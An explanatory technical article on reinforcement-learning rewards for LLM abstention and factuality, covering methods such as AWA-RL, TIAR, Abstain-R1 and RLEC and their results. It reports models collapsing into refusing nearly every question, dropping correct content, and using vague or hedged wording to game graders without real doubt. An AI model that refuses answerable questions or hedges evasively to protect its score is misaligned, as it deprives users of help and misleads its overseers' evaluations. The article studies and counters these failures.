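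An abstention credit of 0.05 favors answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 5%, and is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.05 for wrong answers. When Zhang and colleagues started training directly from the instruction-tuned model, this credit was enough to make it refuse 99.9% of the questions. They attribute this to how easy it is to refuse. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation probably contributed, because in a group of only wrong answers and abstentions it gives a credit of 0.05 the same effect as 0.5. A fading KL term cannot explain the failure, because they had removed that term.

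Their remedy, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), sets the credit for abstaining in two steps. Before training with abstention, they estimate the model's success rate s on each question. The basic credit is 1 − s^γ, where any s below 5% is raised to 5%. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes abstaining less attractive. For a question with a 25% success rate, the credit is 0.75 with γ = 1 and 0.24 with γ = 0.2.

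During training, AWA-RL compares the actual refusal rate with the rate implied by these credits. If the model refuses too often, AWA-RL lowers the credit, which would reach −1 if the model refused everything. Suppose the expected refusal rate is 30% and the actual rate is 65%, halfway between 30% and 100%. A basic credit of 0.24 then falls halfway to −1, to −0.38, so a refusal scores worse than a wrong answer. If the model refuses too seldom, AWA-RL raises the credit. It smooths these changes over several steps to reduce the effect of random variation between batches.

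The results below are averages over HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset. The remaining responses were wrong answers. In the lower half of the table, the model had first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without example searches** | | | |
| No credit for abstaining | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
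| Fixed credit of 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| **After example searches** | | | |
| No credit for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed credit of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

AWA-RL prevented the collapse in the upper half. In the lower half, it gave 4.1 more right answers per hundred questions than the fixed credit, with almost the same number of errors. This suggests that adjusting the credit helped the model choose better which questions to decline, as well as limiting how many it declined.

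The lower half also shows how much the starting point matters. Once the model had learned to search, even a fixed credit of 0.8 did not cause a collapse, and the model still got 42.6% right. Zhang and colleagues had also removed training questions that the model always or never got right, which left fewer questions it had little chance of answering.

The correction has to act before the model refuses everything, because a group containing only refusals has no effect on training, whatever reward a refusal gets. The value of γ also needs tuning. Without example searches, the model trained with γ = 1 answered 32.2% of questions correctly and abstained on 36.0%. The evidence comes from one 7B model. The method also needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate the success rates.

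### Reweighting abstentions by the group's success rate

*TIAR* keeps the ordinary three-way reward with a penalty of 1. After GRPO calculates the advantages, *TIAR* adds 1 − 2a to the advantage of each abstention, where a is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. The advantages of right and wrong answers stay the same, which avoids the coupling problem.

Consider two groups of eight replies, each with two abstentions:

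- With five right answers and one wrong one, a is 0.83. The abstentions' advantage falls from −0.71 to −1.37, so the update discourages abstaining more strongly.
- With six wrong answers, a is 0. The advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.73, so the update encourages abstaining more strongly.

The adjustment protects questions that the model still attempts and usually gets right. But it also strengthens the push toward refusal in the groups that *KARL* identifies as the cause of the early rise in abstention. If most training questions are hard, it could add to the pressure that Che and colleagues describe. When the whole group abstains, the adjustment has no effect because there are no attempted answers to measure.

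The evaluation used AbstentionBench, a collection of test sets with questions that a model should decline, such as those with false premises or missing information. Its main measure combines the share of these questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. By this measure, *TIAR* beat the fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets. Average accuracy was 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% without it.

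That is a small advantage, from one run of 20 steps. In the paper, multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 also made both accuracy and abstention collapse, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 1 did not, possibly because results vary greatly from run to run. A single seed cannot rule that out. Training with the fixed reward did not collapse in this comparison either, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the adjustment prevents runaway refusal.

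### Penalising refusal of answerable questions

A developer who knows which training questions have answers can directly penalise refusals of those questions. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this in *Abstain-R1* with a 3-billion-parameter model. About 70% of their reinforcement learning questions had an answer, and the rest did not, for example because a mathematics problem asked for x² + y without defining y.

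| Reply | Question with an answer | Question without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer, or any answer where none exists | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with a correct explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |

A model that refused everything would average between −0.61 and −0.40 points per question, depending on its explanations, while one that answered everything wrongly would average 0. These averages exclude a separate point the model could earn for using the required format. Refusing everything is therefore a poor strategy, so the first condition for the collapse does not hold.

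The extra credit for an explanation also reduces the incentive to answer unanswerable questions with a bare "I don't know". A second language model judges each explanation against a reference. Liang and colleagues chose a strict judge for training so that poor explanations would be less likely to earn the credit. Before reinforcement learning, they had fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples, including some refusals with explanations, so it had already learned the behaviour they wanted to reinforce.

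They report that the model became much better at declining unanswerable questions and still performed well on the rest. They describe its behaviour on unanswerable questions as competitive with that of far larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

This reward addresses a different problem from a hallucination penalty. A question about an obscure person's birthday has an answer, so the model loses 1 point for saying "I don't know", even when that is true. If it has a 1% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.01 points on average. The penalty for refusing prevents blanket refusal, but it rewards guessing about facts the model has never learned even more strongly than a binary reward does.

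## Vague, short and hedged answers

When a model writes a biography, it can avoid a penalty without saying "I don't know". It can leave out the details it is least sure of, write "in the early twentieth century" instead of a date, or add "possibly" to a guess. None of these counts as a refusal, so a low refusal rate does not show that a model still gives full answers.

### How precision rewards saying less

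Evaluators usually grade a long reply by splitting it into claims short enough to check one at a time, then looking for evidence for each. Factual precision is the fraction of claims that are supported. A biography with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75. If the model cuts it to five claims, all supported, precision rises to 1.0, but the biography loses two thirds of its correct information.

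Precision is an average, so adding a claim raises it only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average existing claim. A model that maximised only precision would not improve its score by adding anything to the one claim it was most confident in.

If the penalty instead applies to each false claim, with a true claim earning 1 point and a false one losing λ, the rule for whole answers applies to each claim separately. The model should include a claim when q, here the chance that the claim is true, is above the answer threshold, and omit it otherwise.

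Some developers instead reward a reply only if it contains no errors. If errors are independent, the chance of earning this reward is the product of the probabilities that each claim is true, so every uncertain claim lowers it.

Suppose a model could make 20 claims about a person. Ten have a 95% chance of being true, five have a 70% chance and five have a 40% chance. The table gives expected values, with the best choice in bold for each penalty and for the all-or-nothing reward.

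| Claims included | True | False | Precision | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
| The 15 above 50% | 13 | 2 | 0.87 | **11** | 7 | 10% |
| The 10 surest | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 9 | **8** | 60% |
| One of the surest | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | **95%** |

Both penalties favour an answer that keeps the ten surest claims. Precision is the same whether the answer keeps all ten or only one, and the all-or-nothing reward favours keeping only one.

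These scores also don't measure how specific a claim is. "She was born in 1931" and "she was born in the twentieth century" each count as one claim, but the second is much less likely to be wrong. A penalty can therefore encourage a model to make a detail vaguer instead of omitting it.

### Training on precision alone

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write long factual replies. They scored the replies with VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks each against web search results.

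The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on the most precise of ten sampled replies to each prompt. This raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but made the replies less detailed, lowering the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

They then used reinforcement learning with several rewards. The win rate below is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's. All figures are averages over six sets of questions.

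| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

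When precision was the only reward, unsupported claims fell by more than half and supported claims increased. The increase is surprising because the paper also warns that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter replies. The reward formula may explain the difference. It divides supported claims by all claims plus one, so a fully accurate reply scores higher if it makes more claims. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, five out of five score 0.83, and 20 out of 20 score 0.95. A reply with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.71, which is still lower than five out of five.

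The win rate fell because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and continued with many facts about immigration law. Almost every claim was true, but the reply contained very little about Wildes.

A reward for the number of supported claims made this worse, because the model increased this reward by adding general statements that were true but less relevant. The relevance reward was a small bonus for replies that a judge model rated above those from a reference model. When trained for precision and relevance together, the model made more supported claims than before training and won more than half of the comparisons. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues based these results on automated judges and did not have people check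 the replies.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss of content. They trained Qwen2.5 14B with a truthfulness reward, which was the average score a small checking model gave to the claims in a reply. They also tried a checklist reward. For each question, they sampled eight replies from the original model and made a checklist of the important claims that Wikipedia supported. This reward encourages the model to include facts it could already state.

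In the table, recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact, two sets of questions that need long answers. As before, the win rate is against the original model.

| Reward | LongWiki: precision / recall | LongFact: precision / recall | LongFact: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.435 / 0.661 | 0.685 / 0.614 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 / 0.369 | 0.793 / 0.633 | 36.8% |
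| Checklist only | 0.424 / 0.678 | 0.672 / 0.729 | 95.0% |
| Both | 0.552 / 0.681 | 0.704 / 0.776 | 94.6% |

On LongWiki, the truthfulness reward raised precision by two thirds and cut recall by almost half. With the combined reward, precision rose less than half as much, but recall ended slightly above its original level. All the trained versions were also penalized for excessive length, which may have contributed to the loss of recall.

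Recall did not fall on LongFact, yet the judge preferred the truthfulness-trained model's replies only 36.8% of the time. On Factory, a harder set, recall was also stable, but the win rate was 15.3%. The replies had evidently become worse in a way that counting claims does not capture. They may have become vaguer, less relevant or less readable, and a win rate cannot distinguish between these problems.

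### Rewarding only replies without an error

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 models with a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which gives the whole reply a single score. For each training prompt, they stored up to ten web pages in advance. A search program selects the eight passages most relevant to the model's reply, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, checks whether the reply contradicts them. The reward is 1 if Qwen3 32B finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

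Unlike the binary reward for short answers, this reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a right answer, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing. This is equivalent to giving a full point for abstaining, or setting the answer threshold at 100%. If the model were trained on this reward alone, it could get the top score by refusing every question or by saying only things too general to contradict. The KL term has to preserve useful answers by keeping the model near its starting point.

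The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The false-claims column averages results over two sets of requests for long replies, and the next two columns cover short questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of replies to general requests.

| Training | False claims in long replies | Wrong on PopQA | Wrong on GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
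| Graded VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward cut the share of false claims in long replies by 39.3%. The graded reward, which gives partial credit for the share of claims that are supported, did almost as well on this measure but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. As Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, their graded reward has no separate term for relevance, so it is closer to the precision-only reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested than to the combination they recommend. The precision-only reward also lowered the win rate.

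The replies became much shorter, but nearly everything the model dropped was false. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model could do this partly because fewer than a third of its original claims were correct. A model that already gets most details right has fewer errors to remove, so the same reward might make it drop more correct information.

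The graded reward appears to have made replies vaguer. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the model trained with it tended to give high-level descriptions and obviously true statements, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward gave more specific detail. Their sample replies illustrate this but don't establish how often it happens.

The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward abstained on 55.2% of the short questions in PopQA and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The published rates imply that right answers fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA, while wrong answers fell much more. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge. It learned to abstain through training on ordinary user requests that called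 for factual replies, with no special set of short questions.

A good balance between accuracy and usefulness depended on the strength of the KL term. In one comparison, a coefficient of 0.001 produced very short, uninformative replies, and 0.003 prevented this. The main 8-billion-parameter run used 0.001 and kept its AlpacaEval score, so the coefficient needed to avoid such replies may differ between models.

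Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability, which helped preserve the final model's abilities. The model trained with the graded reward lost about 23% of its AlpacaEval score, so the two runs may have followed different stopping rules. If so, part of the difference in AlpacaEval scores could come from when training stopped.

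### When a strict reward removes useful content

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar all-or-nothing reward in *From Refuse to Richness* and found a substantial loss of content. For each question, two language models each wrote a checklist of required and optional points, and a third model merged the two. A reply can earn up to 0.8 for the required points. It can earn the remaining 0.2 for optional points only if it includes every required point.

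They compared rewards on Qwen3 4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Each cell below gives the share of replies with no unsupported sentence, the checklist score and the average number of claims.

| Reward | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek's Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% / 0.459 / 16.0 | 21% / 0.364 / 19.4 |
| All-or-nothing support | 41% / 0.334 / 11.7 | 51% / 0.163 / 8.6 |
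| Support and checklist, equally weighted | 26% / 0.480 / 23.0 | 50% / 0.457 / 17.3 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27% / 0.499 / 24.9 | 38% / 0.461 / 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 10% / 0.546 / 36.0 | 15% / 0.528 / 34.5 |

The all-or-nothing reward lowered the checklist score by 27% for Qwen and 55% for the Llama model. In early runs with this reward, the Llama model's replies became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore gave a fixed penalty to replies too short to judge, but the trained models still omitted required points. They also became worse at creative writing, where factual support matters little. Qwen's win rate against a fixed comparison model fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

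Adding the checklist to the reward restored the lost content, but the effect on accuracy differed between the models. The Llama model had almost as many fully supported replies as with the all-or-nothing reward alone, and its checklist score nearly tripled. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it had evidently been leaving out far more than it needed to for accuracy. Qwen kept only about a quarter of its gain in fully supported replies. With the checklist as the only reward, both models included more required points but had fewer fully supported replies than before training.

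The results for content may differ because the two all-or-nothing rewards penalised different things. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalised only contradictions, so a true detail that the retrieved passages did not mention had no effect on the reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues also penalised unsupported sentences, so a reply could lose the whole reward over a true detail if the judge found no support for it. The studies also measured content differently, and a reply can contain as many correct claims as before but omit the points that the question most needed.

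*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reran the graded VeriScore reward and the binary retrieval-augmented reward and scored the models on F1, which is high only if precision and content are both high. In the earlier example, with a target of 20 supported claims, a reply with 15 supported claims out of 20 has an F1 of 0.75. A reply with five out of five has an F1 of only 0.40, because it contains a quarter of the target. The table gives averages over five sets of questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

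| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Training to abstain | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| Graded VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Reliability labels | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Neither reward changed the F1 of the two smaller Qwen models by as much as one point, so any gain in precision was either small or came with a loss of supported claims. Llama's F1 rose by more than six points, so the result depends on the model. Training to abstain did worst by a wide margin, because a model that refuses a request for a long reply also withholds everything it could have said correctly.

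The last row is Luo and colleagues' own method, so they had an interest in its success. They use web searches to check the claims in each step of a model's reasoning, then label the step reliable or unreliable according to how many of its claims are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening anything that came from an unreliable step. The model learns from these examples to label its own reasoning and write a more cautious answer. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, average precision rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. The method lets a model remove or qualify one doubtful detail without refusing the whole request. But F1 doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from softening claims and how much from removing them.

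### How graders treat hedged replies

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly naming the capital of Australia. It answers "I'm not certain, but it may be Canberra" when it is right and "I'm not certain, but it may be Sydney" when it is wrong. Its score depends on how the grader treats the hedge. The table gives the results for a penalty of 3.

| How the grader treats a hedged answer | If right | If wrong | Expected score |
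|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the words of doubt | 1 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Counts it as an abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts a right one as right and a wrong one as an abstention | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Accepts it as right in either case | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the grader ignores the words of doubt, hedging has no effect on the score. If it counts every hedged answer as an abstention, hedging a correct answer loses a point. Under the third treatment, the expected score of a hedged answer is q, the model's chance of being right. This is higher than the 0 points for abstaining unless the model has no chance of being right, and higher than the expected score of a plain answer unless the model is certain. The model can then score best by hedging almost every answer, without learning which ones are doubtful.

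Hedging can increase a model's reward even if the grader misses only some hedged errors. If the grader penalises half of them and counts the rest as abstentions, the average penalty for a hedged error falls from 3 to 1.5. The threshold for a hedged answer then falls from 75% to 60%, so the model gains by giving some answers that the reward's designer wanted it to withhold.

The same problem can arise in long replies. A check that looks only for contradictions will usually pass "she may have studied in Vienna" even if she studied in Prague. It will also pass "she studied in Europe", which is true but less specific. A tool that extracts claims before checking them must treat "may have studied in Vienna" either as a claim about where she studied or as a claim only about what is possible.

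*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* shows how much these decisions can affect a score. In an experiment on penalties stated in the prompt, it classified 1,000 replies from OLMo 3 7B, an open model, in two ways. In the first, a language model read the whole reply and judged whether it attempted an answer. In the second, a fixed rule counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "unknown".

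The language model and the rule agreed on 793 replies and disagreed on 207. The language model counted 143 of the 207 as abstentions where the rule counted them as answers, and the rule counted the other 64 as abstentions where the language model counted them as answers. The first group could include replies that discuss several candidates without choosing one. The second could include replies such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra", because "not sure" triggers the rule even when an answer follows.

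With a penalty of 3, the model scored −0.234 points per question by the first method and −0.543 by the second, a gap of 0.309. The two methods classified abstentions differently, which accounted for 0.273 of this gap. The rest arose because the second score used answers the model gave when told never to abstain.

Those forced answers also show why the classification mattered so much. They were right on 18% of the 143 questions in the first group, so counting those replies as answers loses an average of 0.18 − 3 × 0.82 = −2.28 points each, while the language model's classification gives each of them 0. This difference lowers the second score by about 0.33 points per question, and the 64 opposite cases offset about 0.05 of that.

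On 240 randomly selected replies from 12 model versions, the language model agreed with reviewed labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a grader that used the fixed rule. A list of phrases is therefore a poor substitute for reading the reply. But even a correct judgement that a reply contains no answer doesn't show whether the model that wrote it was unable to answer or could have answered but didn't commit.

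Across the 12 versions, 7.7% of replies were abstentions that did not open with a statement of ignorance, and 12.7% were abstentions that did. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions lacked this opening statement. The experiment used publicly released models and did not train them with a penalty, so the figures do not show that penalties increase evasion. However, models already produce such replies, and reinforcement learning could make them more frequent if the grader does not penalize them.

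### Useful and evasive hedging

The evidence that penalties make models vague or evasive is much weaker than the evidence that they make models abstain. Researchers count abstentions directly and have found large increases in several models and types of question. They also count missing claims, but with conflicting results. The evidence for vagueness is mostly sample replies and lower ratings from judge models, and those ratings can also fall because a reply is short or off topic.

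Hedging is useful when the doubt it expresses matches the chance of error. To test this, an evaluator can compare the accuracy of hedged and plain answers. Suppose a model gets 74 of 100 answers right and adds "I think" to 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 and 54 of the other 60 are right, the phrase separates answers with 50% accuracy from answers with 90% accuracy. If instead 30 of the 40 and 44 of the 60 are right, accuracy is about the same in both groups, and the user learns almost nothing from the phrase.

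A stricter test would check whether claims marked "probably" or "possibly" are correct as often as those words imply. The evaluator first has to decide what percentage each word stands for, and readers may not agree. Training a model to state its confidence as a number avoids this step.

Evasive hedging protects the score without reflecting real doubt. One way to detect it is to repeat the question and require a single specific answer. If a model first writes "in the early 1930s" but then gives the correct year 95% of the time, its first answer was needlessly vague, whereas a rate of only 20% would make the vagueness reasonable. Chen, Asai and colleagues used this kind of check for abstention when they required answers to short questions. The same method would work for vague replies if the evaluator also checks whether the vague version was true.

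Developers can also penalise hedging during training. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this for image captions, where "a red or orange car" is harder to mark wrong than "a red car". It counts such alternatives for objects, colours and numbers, and allows longer captions to contain more of them. Beyond that allowance, each further one reduces the reward by a constant proportion, according to the formula

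reward × exp(−c × number above the allowance).

If c were 0.5, three alternatives above the allowance would reduce the reward to 22% of its original value. The allowance is meant to leave room for natural uncertainty while discouraging systematic attempts to exploit the judge.

The formula depends on the number of alternatives and the length of the caption, but not on whether the doubt is justified. A badly lit photograph may justify more alternatives than the formula allows, while a clear one may justify none. A model could also avoid the penalty by writing "a reddish car", which is just as vague but contains no "or".

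## Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model trained with one fixed penalty applies the same threshold to every question. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every context, because an error does more harm in some contexts than in others. Inventing the weight limit of a lift is dangerous, especially if the invented limit is too high, whereas inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm. With a fixed penalty, a developer who wants the model to be more cautious about lifts than about acronyms has to retrain it or switch to another one.

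Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule with each question, so that a model can adjust to it as students do when they know how an exam is marked. They call this format an open rubric. For example, the rule might give 75% of a point for abstaining, which sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for errors. If the rule has no penalty for errors, the model should guess.

A stated rule also makes a test easier to interpret, because a model can't lose points for answering as if a different penalty applied. But people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so good results with a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary use.

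### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the format on four leading models from the second half of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To each SimpleQA question, they added a rule with a threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, corresponding to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose.

They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers the question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives scores with λ = 1, in points per hundred questions.

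| Model | No rule stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule in the prompt improved all four scores, and adding the safeguard improved them further. When the prompt stated no rule and models were scored on accuracy alone, the safeguard lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to reject it.

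Although the models had become more cautious, all four scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties (λ) of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right with λ = 3, and fewer than 90% with λ = 9. The safeguard raised their scores at these penalties too, so comparing two answers from the same model identified some of the answers it should have withheld.

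### Warnings of severe penalties

*Honesty over Accuracy* found a much weaker response to stated penalties. It tested 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, on GSM8K, GPQA and the medical exam questions in MedQA. The prompts allowed "I don't know" and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. On GSM8K, abstention stayed close to zero even when the penalty was 100.

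Answering nearly everything is reasonable at the lowest penalty, λ = 1, where a model that gets 90% of questions right scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points per question. With λ = 100, the same behaviour scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question.

The paper concludes that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer. That conclusion is too general, because the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stated threshold. Those models were mostly newer, and they were tested on different questions, from SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. A model may be better at detecting that it lacks a fact than at detecting an error in its own calculation.

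### A line that permits abstention

Abstention can also rise for reasons unrelated to the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a November 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Dongsun Moon, separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of telling the model that it may abstain. The main experiment used 500 short factual questions and 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), taken from three stages of post-training in each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

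Moon used the same wording for the threshold as Kalai and colleagues. Half the prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line to the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which is equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 to 9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

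A high abstention rate at one threshold is not evidence that a model follows the penalty. With the line in the prompt and a threshold of 0.75, the models declined nine questions in ten, but they declined just as many when the penalty was only 1.

Moon also looked at models that abstained less, because 93% leaves little room for an increase. Four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, declined 38% to 66% of the questions when the prompt contained the line. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

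Other wording changes affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, a request for a short reply reduced average abstention from 20% to 9%. A prompt that asked the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, without mentioning a threshold, produced 55% abstention. The "I abstain" line names a way to abstain and also restricts the form of the reply, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Since the request for a short reply lowered abstention, naming a way to abstain is the more likely cause of the increase.

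Ignoring the threshold lowered the models' scores. With the line and a threshold of 0.5, the models answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Moon also had each model rate whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the ratings to match measured accuracy, and gave the answer only if the adjusted rating exceeded 0.5. This method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With λ = 1, it scored about 18 points per hundred questions, compared with 5 when the models decided for themselves whether to answer.

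The advantage depends on the threshold and on good data for the adjustment. At a threshold of 0.75, there was no clear difference. When Moon based the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which covers less familiar facts, the method scored below zero at that threshold.

### Checking whether decisions follow the threshold

A model's confidence isn't directly visible, but Moon points out that some patterns of decisions break the rule whatever the confidence is, as long as the stated threshold does not change it:

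- The model answers more questions when the threshold rises.
- The model declines a question at one threshold and answers it at a higher one.

Without the "I abstain" line, the models did both. Checkpoints made inconsistent decisions across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 on an average of 13.5% of questions, with a range of 1.4% to 40.1% between checkpoints. These percentages are not exact failure rates, because some reversals may be noise and a stated threshold might itself affect how confident a model is.

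A model that declines every question passes both checks, so passing them doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold. With the line, only 0.2% to 7.6% of questions had inconsistent decisions, largely because the models declined nearly every question. The final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. It got 32% of those right when it had to answer, so declining them all was better than answering them all, but it probably should have answered some of them. An evaluator therefore also needs to know which questions the model answers and how often it would have been right on the ones it declines.

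Another test gave the model the probability that its answer was correct, so it didn't have to estimate this itself. The prompt included the answer, this probability and the threshold, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 0.8, for example, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

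This score is somewhat harsh, because a model whose responses change gradually scores well below 1 even if the change is centred on the right threshold. Some of the models also weighted their own assessment of the answer as heavily as the stated probability. When the prompt described a quiz in general terms, without a question or an answer, the average rose to 0.182.

Two larger models did better on this test. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 0.31. But their abstention rates on real questions rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9. A model may be able to compare two numbers in a prompt without applying the same comparison to its own uncertainty.

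### Training with random thresholds

In work released in December 2025, Wu and colleagues tried to teach the comparison through reinforcement learning. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, picks a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each training question, states the matching penalty in the prompt and uses that penalty in the reward. They trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024.

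Abstention and error rates hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. The model declined too many questions even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer is not penalized, and often got fewer right than a model trained with a binary reward. Training made the model more cautious in general but did not teach it when to be cautious. Errors fell during training, but a higher threshold did not improve the ratio of right to wrong answers.

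Wu and colleagues suggested that switching between thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy. They called the experiments preliminary and then trained models to state their confidence instead.

He and colleagues reproduced the failure in October 2026 and traced it to two features of the training. First, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the penalty's size in most groups of replies. Second, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so if the division is removed, a few questions with very high thresholds can dominate an update.

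### How RLEC scales the rewards

The method that He and colleagues propose, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), leaves out the division and makes the rewards smaller at high thresholds. It multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b controls how strongly they shrink:

- a right answer earns (1 − t)^b;
- a wrong answer earns −t(1 − t)^(b − 1);
- "I don't know" earns 0.

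The expected score of answering is then (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t). The first factor is always positive, so the expected score is still positive exactly when q is above t. The table gives the rewards for a right and a wrong answer.

| Threshold | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 / −0.11 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.32 / −2.85 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

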